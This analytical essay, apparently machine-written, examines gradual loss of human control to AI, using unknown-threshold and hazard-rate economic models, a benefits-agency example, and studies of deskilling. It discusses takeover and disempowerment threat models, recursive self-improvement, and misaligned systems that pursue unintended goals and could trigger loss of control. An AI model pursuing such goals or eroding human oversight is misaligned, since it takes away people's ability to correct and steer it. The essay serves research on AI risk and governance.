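# Unknown tipping thresholds and precaution against gradual loss of control to AI

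## Losing control by small steps, and why the location of the limit matters

Gradual loss of control to artificial intelligence (AI) is a proposed scenario in which people could lose the power to steer their own institutions without AI systems seizing it in any single event. Governments, companies and individuals hand over decisions a few at a time, usually for sensible local reasons, and at some point they can no longer take them back. In the better-known takeover scenario, by contrast, a highly capable system acts abruptly and against its makers.

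Economists have long studied how far to go when each further step brings a benefit now but crossing a limit, whose location nobody knows, would do lasting damage. A fleet can catch a little more fish each year, but past some level the stock collapses. Emissions can warm the climate a little further, but past some level an ice sheet melts for good. The same question arises for delegation to AI if delegation has such a limit, which is in dispute.

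In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes three of the things "loss of control" can mean. Domination means AI systems hold illegitimate power over what people do, incapacitation means people can no longer build decent lives for themselves, and disenfranchisement means humanity has lost its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales was writing about takeover, but disenfranchisement fits the gradual case well, since a population could keep its comforts and still lose its influence over those decisions.

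### Four steps at one agency

Suppose an agency uses an AI system to help decide disability benefit claims. At first the system summarises files and drafts letters, while caseworkers make every decision. Later it recommends an outcome, which the caseworker accepts or overrules. Then the system decides and a caseworker signs the decision. Finally, caseworkers stop signing decisions, and staff see only the cases that somebody appeals.

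Real agencies are at different points on this path. The US Veterans Benefits Administration is near the start. In 2021 it piloted a tool at a single station that finds and summarises medical and service records for claims processors, and GovCIO Media & Research reported that the office plans to expand its use of such technology. Elsewhere there is pressure to take the last step. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, who said that after staff and contract cuts the government no longer has the resources to keep a person checking what AI does. Rojas would let AI agents run unattended only with minimal privileges, on closely monitored networks. An adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, speaking at the same event, wanted to keep the human check. Rojas was talking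 about IT work, not benefit claims, but the same argument about staff shortages could easily be made there.

At the imagined agency, every step has a benefit. AI drafting saves typing and takes no authority from anyone. AI recommendations make decisions more consistent. Once caseworkers agree with nearly all of them, reading the whole file seems like a waste of time, and soon requiring a signature seems to cause delay while catching very few errors. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the pattern this way: "Each delegation seems rational in isolation". *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions that treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck will rationally remove it, and that the deeper delegation then weakens human capacity.

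The accounts of each separate step leave out this wearing away. The agency stops training caseworkers because the software does their work. The experienced ones retire. New rules come out in a form that suits the software, and the old manual goes out of date. If the agency changes its mind ten years later, it can require human signatures again in an afternoon, but the people signing will not know how to judge a claim. The loss is then irreversible in the sense that returning to the earlier level of delegation does not undo it, at least within the period that matters for the decision. Even if the agency could rebuild its workforce in fifteen years, that may be far too long for the claimants.

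Plenty of harm from automation is reversible, even when it is severe. Michigan automated the review of its unemployment claims in 2013, and within two years the system had led to fraud charges against more than 40,000 people, with demands for roughly five times what they had received. Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports that lawsuits and settlements later brought repayments and damages to many of those wrongly accused. The system was a disaster for the people involved, but outsiders could see the errors and sue, and the state could still pay people back. A loss of control would be irreversible only if these ways of correcting errors had stopped working.

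Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, place the limit at much the same point. They argue that delegation to AI becomes permanent disempowerment only when effective decision rights, alternatives to the AI system and institutions able to revise the arrangement no longer offer people a realistic way back. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, similarly does not treat an individual's deference to an AI system as a problem in itself.

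A single agency that loses its caseworkers can hire from the next state or borrow a retired manager. Once all agencies have taken the same steps in the same decade, there is nobody left to hire or borrow, so the limit for a society may differ from the limit for any one office.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest argument that a whole society could lose control by small steps. It starts from the claim that institutions serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions depend on human labour and thought. A state needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, so it has reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content, and the clerks and soldiers can refuse an order. In the United States, about 60% of national income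 has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. The economy produces what people want largely because people earn its wages and spend them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

AI could remove companies' and governments' dependence on people. Firms that insist on close human oversight would lose business to firms that do not, and states face similar pressure from rival states, so restraint partly depends on getting everyone to hold back together. Some of the change may happen before the technology is ready, since neither workers nor employers have much reason to invest in skills that they expect AI to replace. As the dependence weakens, people lose some of the leverage it gave them. A strike does little to a company with few workers, and a government funded by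 taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to voters.

The closest thing to evidence for this link is the record of "rentier states", whose governments live on oil or similar revenue and so need less from their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as cases in which a state grew more independent of its population. The comparison supports a tendency but cannot show how far it goes, because even those states still rely on human officials and police.

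On this account, gradual loss of control is hard to reverse because the remedies weaken one another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the state responds by paying everyone an income. People then depend on the state for their living, while the state no longer needs their taxes. Companies that have grown rich on AI can meanwhile spend money to influence regulation and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of influence could become "effectively irreversible". They also warn that it might happen during rapid growth and apparent prosperity, in which case the usual indicators would look healthy while people lost control. They believe that people can still intervene, though they add that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

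The argument is weaker when it moves from people losing influence to their being unable to recover it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of this type include only feedback that makes matters worse. Disruptive technology has provoked organised resistance, from the machine-breaking of the Luddites in 1811–1812 to recent strikes by screenwriters over AI, and different political systems have absorbed such technology at different speeds. Jedlička therefore expects trajectories that branch and sometimes reverse. Kulveit and colleagues answer that a state with automated surveillance and policing could stop unrest before it had any effect. But this assumes that a good deal of delegation has already happened, so it explains why resistance might fail late in the process much better than why it should fail early, when strikes and elections still have an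 effect. The objection is a reason to think the drift is less likely to run its full course, but it leaves open what happens if it does.

### Damage that builds up until something breaks

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, contrasts the "decisive" catastrophe of the takeover stories with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. The paper compares this to a frog in slowly heating water. Its main scenario is set in 2040, after years of AI-driven manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance and unemployment. A cyberattack that a sturdier society might have survived then blacks out power grids across three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people who have learned to distrust all information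 cannot agree on a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

In Kasirzadeh's accumulative account, fragility builds up, and handing decisions to AI is only one of its sources. A measure of delegation therefore captures the argument of Kulveit and colleagues better than Kasirzadeh's. The timing also differs, because in Kasirzadeh's account a society can become unable to survive a shock years before one arrives.

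Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as COVID-19 demonstrated. This only partly answers the objection. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can reach every country within weeks, but most of what it disrupted recovered, and the hypothesis requires a permanent collapse.

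Both accounts say the loss of control could be permanent, but neither identifies the point at which it becomes so. Kulveit and colleagues list the "key thresholds or tipping points" among the questions still to research. Kasirzadeh leaves the value of the critical thresholds to other work and treats the search for early warning signals as an open problem. The thresholds have still not been found. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) repeats the call to find them and cautions that people might not notice subtle losses of control until they have already ceded authority. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), a toy model of dependence on AI, does give a critical value, but that value comes from the model's equations and not from measurement.

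### What a threshold changes

*Key concepts* (Lenton, Abrams and colleagues, 2023) defines a tipping point as a threshold beyond which change in a system sustains itself. It gives the example of someone leaning back in a chair, who will swing upright again after a slight tilt but fall to the floor after tilting past the balance point. Its example of irreversibility is the Greenland ice sheet. As the ice sheet melts, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster. Once it had gone, returning to pre-industrial temperatures would not regrow it; that would take an even colder climate.

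Thresholds and irreversibility are separate properties, though people often conflate them. The glossary of IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, makes failure to return to the earlier state part of its definition of a *tipping point*. Lenton and colleagues allow for tipping points that are gradual or reversible, and they hold that social systems can tip as well as physical ones. The case for special caution about delegating to AI requires both a threshold and irreversibility.

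Scientists can be confident that a threshold exists and still be quite uncertain where it is. Global Tipping Points' *Earth System Tipping Point Risks* puts the central estimate for warm-water coral reefs at 1.2°C of warming, a level the world has already passed, and judges that the great ice sheets have been at risk since at least 1°C. Every further 0.1°C makes a crossing more likely. Those estimates rest on physical models and observations, but there is no agreed way to measure how much people have delegated to AI, let alone an agreed level at which to worry.

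A rough scale still helps. The delegation level runs from 0, where people make every decision, to 1, where AI makes them all. The imagined agency might, for example, be at 0.2 when AI drafts, 0.4 when it recommends, 0.6 when it decides but a person must sign, and 0.8 when it decides alone. It would reach 1 only if the software also wrote the rules and heard the appeals. The spacing is arbitrary, and a single number may not be able to describe delegation at all.

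If the only harm from moving up this scale were a growing number of wrongly refused claims, the agency could count the errors and stop where the next step would do more harm than good. If it went too far, it could step back and the extra errors would cease. But stepping back no longer helps once the agency has crossed an irreversible threshold. Watching the results may not help much either, because everything can go well right up to the threshold. A run of successful steps is some evidence that the threshold is not among the levels already tried, but it doesn't guarantee that the next level is safe.

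If officials knew that the limit lay at 0.7, they could go to 0.6, enjoy the savings and stay there. Because they do not know where it lies, any step into the untried part of the scale could cross it, so caution has to begin earlier. The gain from a step may still well be worth a small chance of disaster, so they should not necessarily stop at once.

Weighing the two requires putting a price on the risk. The loss from crossing the threshold is the drop in the present value of everything that comes afterwards. The precautionary premium is that loss multiplied by the chance that the next step crosses the threshold, and it should be counted as a cost of taking the step. Suppose that letting the software decide alone would save the agency $15 million in total, and that losing control of the benefits system for good would cost $10 billion. If the chance of crossing is one in 500, the premium is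 $20 million and the step is not worth taking. If the chance is one in 1,000, the premium is $10 million and the step is worth taking as long as its ordinary costs are below the remaining $5 million. These figures are invented, but real decisions can also depend on the difference between two small probabilities that no official could tell apart by intuition. The economists Derek Lemoine and Christian Traeger worked out a charge of this kind for climate policy.

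Anyone assessing a real step must first ask whether delegation in this case has a threshold and whether crossing it would be irreversible. The evidence to check is the state of human skills and of the practical means of taking control back. If the assessor is confident that there is no irreversible threshold, ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough. Otherwise, the assessor needs to estimate where the threshold might lie, which gives the chance that the next step crosses it, and then how large the loss would be, which gives the premium and so how far it is worth going. The assessor must correct that result if harm takes years to appear, because an earlier step may already have crossed the threshold, and again if rivals will go ahead whatever this agency does. The choice between taking the step, refusing it, and spending money to make it easier to undo should wait until this work is done.

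## Checking whether delegation to AI has an irreversible threshold

Before estimating the risk of delegating more to AI, an assessor needs to know what kind of risk it is. Five questions help determine this. Does one quantity build up as people delegate more? Does control break down at some level, or decline gradually? Would reversing the delegation fail to restore control? Is the location of the limit unknown, or do people just disagree about it? Does the danger come from delegating more, or from time spent at a given level? Most of the answers are fairly clear for the Greenland ice sheet but less so for delegation to AI, where they also differ between a benefits office and an AI laboratory.

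### One quantity that builds up

Delegation to AI has no unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide. Each tonne adds to the same atmosphere wherever it comes from, and much of it stays there long after emissions stop. The obvious candidate for delegation is the share of decisions that AI makes without human review, but that share depends heavily on what one counts.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI is automating parts of AI research and development but that humans remain involved. According to Decrypt's account of Google DeepMind's findings, AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, yet about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The laboratory has therefore delegated more than half of its programming if delegation is measured by who wrote the code, but about 12% if it is measured by the share of changes that needed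 no human involvement. Both figures are valid, but neither accounts for how much a particular change matters.

"Human review" can also mean different things. Suppose that caseworkers at the imagined benefits agency sign all 100,000 decisions a year but open the file in only 5,000 of them. The share of decisions that people review is 100% if a signature counts as review, but 5% if they have to open the file. Dropping the signature requirement would look like the agency's largest step towards delegation, although most of the authority had already passed to the software without any change in the official procedure. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) points out that European data protection law already faces this problem. The law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they significantly affect someone, and regulators have said that a token human check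 does not exempt an organisation from the rule. A better measure of delegation would count the decisions made without the involvement of anyone who had the knowledge, time and authority to change the outcome.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for just one industry, AI research. These include how researchers spend their time, how far companies use AI in high-stakes decisions, what AI systems have permission to do, and how well human oversight worked in retrospect. They think no single metric is enough. For instance, more use of AI in high-stakes decisions is more worrying if defects in the AI's work are also rising. They ultimately want to track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets.

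That gap need not widen as delegation grows. AI that writes code leaves researchers more time for checking, and it produces detailed logs. A company can also monitor an AI agent continuously, which human employees would not accept. Chan and colleagues compare this to higher-level programming languages, which let developers write more complex software than they could in assembly code while keeping its behavior roughly as intended. But researchers who stop hands-on work may lose the detailed understanding they need to spot errors, and faster research produces more to check. Two laboratories at the same delegation level could therefore have quite different amounts of control, which is a serious problem for any 0-to-1 scale.

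The danger of delegating to AI also depends on the setting. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, contrasts a military system that only scans and transliterates archive documents with one actively used for targeting. Both might run without supervision, but a malfunction in the second could kill people.

An agency can bring back signatures tomorrow and lower the share of decisions it delegates, so that share doesn't accumulate as carbon dioxide does. But the agency also gradually loses the capacity to take decisions back, which is harder to see, as experienced staff leave, manuals go out of date, and other offices redesign their work around the software. On this view, the delegation level resembles the yearly rate of emissions, and the lost capacity resembles the gas already in the air. An agency that stays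 at 0.8 keeps adding to the loss. The single number is good enough for comparing one office before and after a step, provided the assessor also records lost capacity, but it is little more than a figure of speech for a whole society.

### A sharp break or a slow decline

A sharp break is easiest to imagine in AI research. Recursive self-improvement means AI building better versions of itself without human guidance. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI say the training of new models is now automated enough to come close to this. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, describes a possible loop in which better AI systems do more of the research, and the results are used to build still better systems. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

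Such a loop could create a threshold. Suppose one unit of improvement in AI lets it find *k* more units, which lead to another *k*² units, and so on. The total is 2 units if *k* is 0.5 and 10 units if *k* is 0.9. Once *k* reaches 1, the total has no limit. Delegating more of the research might raise *k* smoothly, but the outcome would still change abruptly near 1. In reality something would eventually slow the growth, and Chan and colleagues mention shortages of computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into real work. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research as of October 2026, so the loop was apparently still weak there. That finding doesn't show how much more delegation it would take to strengthen the loop.

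Research could also speed up sharply without a loss of control. Scribner notes that reaching recursive self-improvement would not be dangerous in itself; researchers fear it in combination with rogue AI agents and a lack of human control. Faster research threatens control by widening the oversight gap. There are more experiments and more code to check each week, and bigger jumps between models raise the stakes of each decision. If people could expand their oversight as quickly, they might keep control.

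In most offices a slow decline seems more likely. The World Economic Forum gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and writes none. The lawyer gradually loses the feel for a strategic omission, and each round of delegation makes the next round of oversight slightly weaker, with no particular contract marking the point of failure. A smooth-erosion model fits this case because each further step reduces control, perhaps by more than the one before, but without a sudden drop. The assessor can then weigh the harm of each step against its benefit in the usual way. If the erosion is permanent, that harm includes all the later years in which people have less control, so a smooth decline can still justify stopping.

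Even if people's influence declines smoothly, they might lose the power to reverse the decline fairly suddenly. Taking control back usually means winning a contest, such as an election, a lawsuit or a strike, and a coalition whose support slips from 52% to 48% goes from winning a majority vote to losing it. But real contests partly depend on chance and people can try again, so the odds of winning would probably fall over a range of influence rather than at a single point.

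### Whether going back restores control

Definitions of loss of control differ on whether it has to be permanent. Stix and colleagues found that the code of practice for general-purpose AI under the EU's AI Act allows for recovery, while the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment, defines the term as having no clear path to regaining control. Stix and colleagues sort cases into three groups by severity and persistence. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult and perhaps very expensive to contain, but containment is possible. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. They then plotted 12 concrete scenarios from the literature and concluded that scholars most often describe the bounded kind.

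That is some evidence against assuming that every loss of control is irreversible. It is weak evidence about gradual delegation, because Stix and colleagues considered human disempowerment too uncertain to include in their taxonomy. A count of published scenarios also reflects what researchers can describe concretely, which may have little to do with what is likely.

Recoverable losses can be very large, but permanence can add a lot to them, as the benefits agency example shows. At a discount rate of 4%, a permanent loss worth $10 billion today is the same as losing $400 million a year for ever. If the agency could restore control after 15 years, it would lose only the first 15 years of that, worth about $4.4 billion today. With a one-in-500 chance of crossing the threshold, the precautionary premium would fall from $20 million to about $8.9 million, which is less than the $15 million that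 the step saves. The step would then be worth taking if its ordinary costs were small. Ignoring those costs and the expense of rebuilding, recovery would have to take about 35 years before the premium outweighed the saving. Because the decision depends on the recovery time, an assessor should estimate it before calling a loss irreversible.

For society as a whole, the optimistic view is that people could retake control once they noticed what was happening, or that disempowerment would be serious but temporary. Kulveit and colleagues argue the other side, but their distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment gives the optimistic view some support. In relative disempowerment, people stay wealthy but lose their share of economic influence, while in absolute disempowerment they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. In the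 relative case, many people would still own capital and receive public payments, and a prosperous population with property and votes doesn't seem helpless.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that the economy, culture and the state affect one another, so a remedy in one can fail because of losses in the others. AI may also give governments much more influence over culture and behaviour, which makes it harder for people to organise. In the past, a regime that failed to meet people's basic needs would eventually collapse because it could not run without them. AI could remove this last safeguard. They think even AI systems that faithfully follow their designers' intentions would not be sufficient protection.

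This reply explains how a loss could become permanent, but it depends on strong links between the systems. The arithmetic is the same as for the research loop. If a 10-point loss of economic influence leads to a 5-point loss of political influence, which leads to a further 2.5-point economic loss, and the losses keep halving, the total settles at 20 points. People would still have some influence left to fight back with. The process would keep going by itself only if each loss caused another at least as large. Nobody has measured these links. They can also work in people's favour, since a law that protects wages leaves workers with more money to spend on politics. I don't think the reply shows that recovery is impossible, but the optimist has no evidence that the links are weak either.

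### Unknown or merely disputed

Suppose one expert puts the benefits agency's limit at 0.5 and another puts it at 0.9. They may lack the evidence to locate it, in which case the assessor should spread some probability over the range between them. They may also mean different things by "limit". If one means the level at which caseworkers start to lose their skills, and the other means the level at which no court could make the agency change course, both could be right, and the average of their answers would match neither level. An easy way to find out why they differ is to ask each expert what observation would change their mind.

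*When AI Builds AI* (2026), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, does something similar for AI research. Drawing on an expert workshop held in July 2025, it sets out where experts agree and disagree about how far automation could go. It also identifies the assumptions behind their views, which explain part of the disagreement, and the evidence that could help settle it.

Stix and colleagues found no agreement on which AI capabilities would make loss of control possible, or on how to account for several capabilities acting together. Researchers disagree about whether an AI system would need to copy itself to spread beyond human control. Stix and colleagues expect that the critical level of any one capability will be difficult to forecast.

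AI companies have drawn lines of their own, but a company can know exactly where its line is without knowing where control becomes irrecoverable. Stix and colleagues cite one of Anthropic's from 2025, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. One of Google DeepMind's concerned whether the use of AI had substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates. In Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the Institute for Security and Technology's director for AI security research addresses the prior problem of distinguishing routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement.

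Both the existence and the location of a threshold are disputed. An assessor can assign some probability to there being no threshold without picking a side, but it would be a mistake to treat the dispute as a reason to set the risk at zero.

### New steps or time spent at a level

Economists use two models of catastrophe, and *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) explains how they differ. In the unknown-threshold model, catastrophe happens as soon as the critical quantity passes an unknown limit. An early version concerned how fast to eat a cake of unknown size. If no catastrophe has happened so far, the decision-maker knows the limit is beyond the levels already tried and rules those levels out of the prior, so the only risk comes from trying new ones.

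In the hazard-rate model, the current level sets the chance of catastrophe in each period. Past steps have no separate effect, and the decision-maker learns nothing from surviving a year because the model treats the rate as known. As long as the rate stays above some minimum, catastrophe will eventually happen, though people can delay it or make it less severe.

When the benefits agency lets software decide alone, it moves to 0.8 on the scale. Under the unknown-threshold model, the one-in-500 chance of losing control applies once, when the agency makes the move. If it keeps control then, it can stay at 0.8 for a century at no further risk. Under a hazard-rate model with a one-in-500 chance *each year*, the risk adds up to about 4% over 20 years and 18% over a century. At a 4% discount rate and with a $10 billion loss, the expected cost of staying at 0.8 indefinitely is about $476 million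 under the hazard-rate model, more than 20 times the $20 million under the unknown-threshold model.

The advice differs just as much. If the threshold model is right, stopping ends the risk. Going back from 0.8 to 0.6 adds no safety, because 0.8 is safe if the agency has not crossed the limit, and going back will not help if it has. Caution therefore helps only before the step. Under the hazard-rate model, the agency still faces a risk every year after it stops. It has to go back or lower the yearly risk by other means, such as better monitoring or tighter limits on what the software can do. If it went back after five years, it would have run a total risk of about 1%.

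The meaning of a good record also depends on the model. If there is an unknown threshold, ten years without incident at a delegation level of 0.6 prove that level safe. If there is instead a yearly risk of unknown size, the same record is weak evidence of safety, because even with a 26% risk each year, ten years in a row without incident would happen about one time in 20.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* leans towards the hazard-rate model. Stix and colleagues expect competition and economic gain to push AI into ever more sensitive work, with wider access and permissions, until society reaches a "state of vulnerability", which they liken to sitting on a powder keg. In that state, an AI system has, or could obtain, enough capability and access to cause a loss of control if something sets it off. The trigger could be misalignment, meaning that the system pursues goals its makers did not intend,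 or an ordinary malfunction. As an example of a malfunction, they mention that older GPT models explained the word "distribute" when users asked about a certain rare string of characters. That was harmless in a chatbot, but they worry about equally unforeseen faults in systems that run something important.

The risk in this state lasts as long as the systems are in use, and any change to a system or its surroundings can alter that risk. Society would therefore remain at risk even if it gave AI no new tasks. Stix and colleagues recommend avoiding this state if possible, and otherwise holding off the danger indefinitely through testing, monitoring, control measures and emergency plans.

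Stix and colleagues go further and say that most paths from a state of vulnerability would eventually lead to loss of control. That is true only if the yearly risk doesn't shrink fast enough. If it started at one in 500 and halved every year as safeguards improved, the total risk over all future years would stay below one in 250. Stix and colleagues do not estimate these probabilities. They argue that nobody could prove in advance that no malfunction will occur, so by the precautionary principle society should assume one will. That may be a sensible rule for planning, but it isn't evidence that catastrophe is likely.

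The two models can be combined. Stix and colleagues describe an unknown threshold that leads into the state of vulnerability, after which the risk persists. Liski and Salanié describe work by other economists with the same structure, in which passing an unknown threshold makes a catastrophe more likely from then on. Another model they mention suits the benefits agency better. In it, people control one quantity, which sets how fast a second one changes, and catastrophe comes when the second passes an unknown limit. Delegation could be the first quantity and lost human capacity the second. An agency that stopped increasing delegation at 0.8 would then keep moving towards the limit as its last experienced caseworkers retired, and it could not tell from the delegation level whether it was safe. Such delays also make a record without incidents weaker evidence of safety than the simple threshold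 model implies.

### Many local thresholds

Perhaps each sector has its own threshold, rather than society having a single one. A power company can lose the ability to run its grid by hand while the courts still work normally. Stix and colleagues name critical infrastructure, the military and AI research as especially high-stakes settings, and these differ in almost every respect relevant to a threshold. For a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, Stix and colleagues would rule out AI deployment whatever the benefits and safeguards, so nobody needs to look for a threshold in those cases.

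Local thresholds make it less likely that every sector is lost, but more likely that at least one is. Suppose ten sectors each have a 2% chance of crossing their own threshold. If the risks are independent, there is an 18% chance that at least one sector crosses, and practically no chance that all ten do. With one shared threshold, there is a 2% chance that all ten cross together, and otherwise none does. With local thresholds, society would probably see an early failure in one sector and could learn from it, and the other sectors could lend people and methods to rebuild the one that failed.

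Sectors are probably not independent, however, since many may buy the same few AI models, adopt them in the same years and cut the same kinds of staff. A failure in one can also spread to others, which is why Stix and colleagues advise checking for cascades even where the setting isn't high-stakes. A global threshold might then be the point at which so many sectors have lost the capacity to run themselves that none can help the rest. Anyone assessing a single step should first estimate the local threshold, then ask how many similar organisations are taking the same step with the same supplier.

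The table matches the models to different kinds of delegation. The matches are judgements, and those for AI research and for society as a whole are the least certain.

| Kind of delegation | Model that fits best | Main reason | Effect of stopping at the current level |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI drafts or summarises, and people still decide | Ordinary cost-benefit analysis | People keep practising the work and can correct errors | Keeps errors at about their present rate |
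| People approve AI decisions with less and less scrutiny | Smooth erosion, possibly with a threshold in lost capacity | Skills fade with disuse, even at a constant level of delegation | Slows the loss but may not end it |
| AI runs power grids or military systems with wide permissions | Hazard rate | A malfunction can happen at any time while the system is in service | Leaves the yearly risk in place |
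| AI does a growing share of AI research | Unknown threshold, perhaps followed by a hazard rate | A feedback loop could take off at an untried level | Avoids the risk of new steps, but not any continuing risk from systems already in use |
| AI replaces human work across the economy, culture and the state | Unknown threshold, with real doubt that one exists | Losses in one area may weaken the means of recovery in the others | Ends the risk only if lost capacity and influence also stop declining |

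## What is known about lost skills and lost capacity to take control back

If the tipping threshold depends on lost human capacity, an assessor needs to know how much people's abilities decline when AI does the work and how well those abilities recover. Researchers have measured the decline several times but have hardly studied recovery. Nearly all the measurements cover individuals over minutes or months, while the worry about irreversibility concerns institutions over decades.

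### Working without the tool

In the most discussed study, Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish colonoscopy centres that had introduced software for spotting polyps. The endoscopists still did some examinations without it. According to the clinical review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 unassisted examinations in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

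The study didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in season or patient mix might explain some of the fall. The margin of error is also wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against blaming AI alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also cites an earlier randomised trial in which this class of software didn't help doctors detect more. People can come to depend on a tool that doesn't help them, but it is less obvious why they would.

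The evidence on students is firmer because it comes from a randomised trial. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, compared students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, with a tutoring version designed to protect learning, or with only textbooks and notes. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that the trial covered nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school over four 90-minute sessions. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an early version of the paper, found that the ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutoring version by 127%. It also found that once the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than students who had never had it. The tutoring version largely avoided this harm.

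These students relied on the chatbot and learned less, but they probably didn't forget mathematics they already knew. The result therefore applies more to new recruits at the benefits agency than to caseworkers with twenty years' experience.

Some of the effect appears within minutes, so it may not all be lost skill. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people fraction problems online, let some of them use GPT-5, and removed it without warning before the last three problems. The AI group solved 57% of those three, against 74% in the control group. The comparison was slightly unfair, because the researchers had dropped anyone who did badly early on, and weak participants with AI could avoid being dropped by copying its answers. When the researchers screened people with an unaided test instead, the gap shrank to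 71% against 77%. Those who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers scored 65%, and those who had asked for hints scored 76%, though participants chose how to use it. Adults don't forget fractions in a quarter of an hour, and participants lost no money by skipping a problem, so the experiments probably measured missed practice and lower effort more than lost ability.

Aviation has a longer history with automation. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* summarises 2014 research by Casner and colleagues, which found that automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to stay aware of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. People would need these same abilities to take control back from AI. *The enrichment paradox* reports that 38% of pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness in related work by Casner and Schooler.

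The benefits agency might not notice any of this from its results. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for people who had not. The gap may be because weaker solvers asked for more help. But the AI users' earlier scores with help overstated how well they would do alone.

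Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, found that programmers' practice records can mislead in a similar way. Yao followed 10,419 users of a programming contest site and looked for a pattern that AI assistance would leave, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Ordinary users who showed the pattern more strongly improved slightly more slowly, by about 6% of the average gain. Users who had qualified for contests that ban AI showed no clear association between the pattern and improvement. Apparently some people use AI in place of practice and others use it to practise better, and their output looks the same until they have to work without it.

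### Whether skills come back

A decline in skill shows that people have become worse at working without AI, but not that the loss is irreversible. Finding out whether they stay worse requires a separate measurement after the AI is removed.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) compared how often 13 endoscopists in Norway found polyps of at least 5 mm before they had AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in total. The six experienced doctors found such polyps in 28.3% of examinations before they had the software, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% afterwards. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from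 its first. Six doctors finished with a lower rate than they started with, five with a higher rate and two with about the same rate.

Budzyń's team tested doctors who were still using AI on other patients, whereas Pedersen's team tested doctors after the AI had been removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. Their trial can't confirm this because it has no unassisted examinations from the middle phase, so these doctors may have lost skill and regained it, or never lost any. The experienced doctors got no measurable benefit from the AI and perhaps never relied on it.

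The sample also doesn't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error extends to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. A lasting loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely, although the two studies counted different kinds of growth. Each doctor had used the software for only months, so the study doesn't show the effects of using it for a whole career.

Other results are mixed. Yao cites a call centre where staff who had worked with an AI assistant handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they first used it, so they had evidently learned something from it. Yao also cites a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, in which senior lawyers who had used AI beat the control group on a later task without it. Junior lawyers who had used AI did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly.

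The endoscopists, students and programmers in these studies could all recover inside working institutions. A hospital that switches off its polyp software still has senior colleagues, a training scheme and a steady supply of patients. Recovery would be harder in an organisation that can no longer train anyone. Yao recalls research on robotic surgery, which let the expert at the console operate with less help from trainees. The usual way of learning surgery stopped working, and some trainees found other ways to learn. The most direct test of irreversibility would be for an office to automate a task for ten years, let its experts leave and then try to take the task back. None of these studies tested anything close to that.

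### A model in which skill collapses

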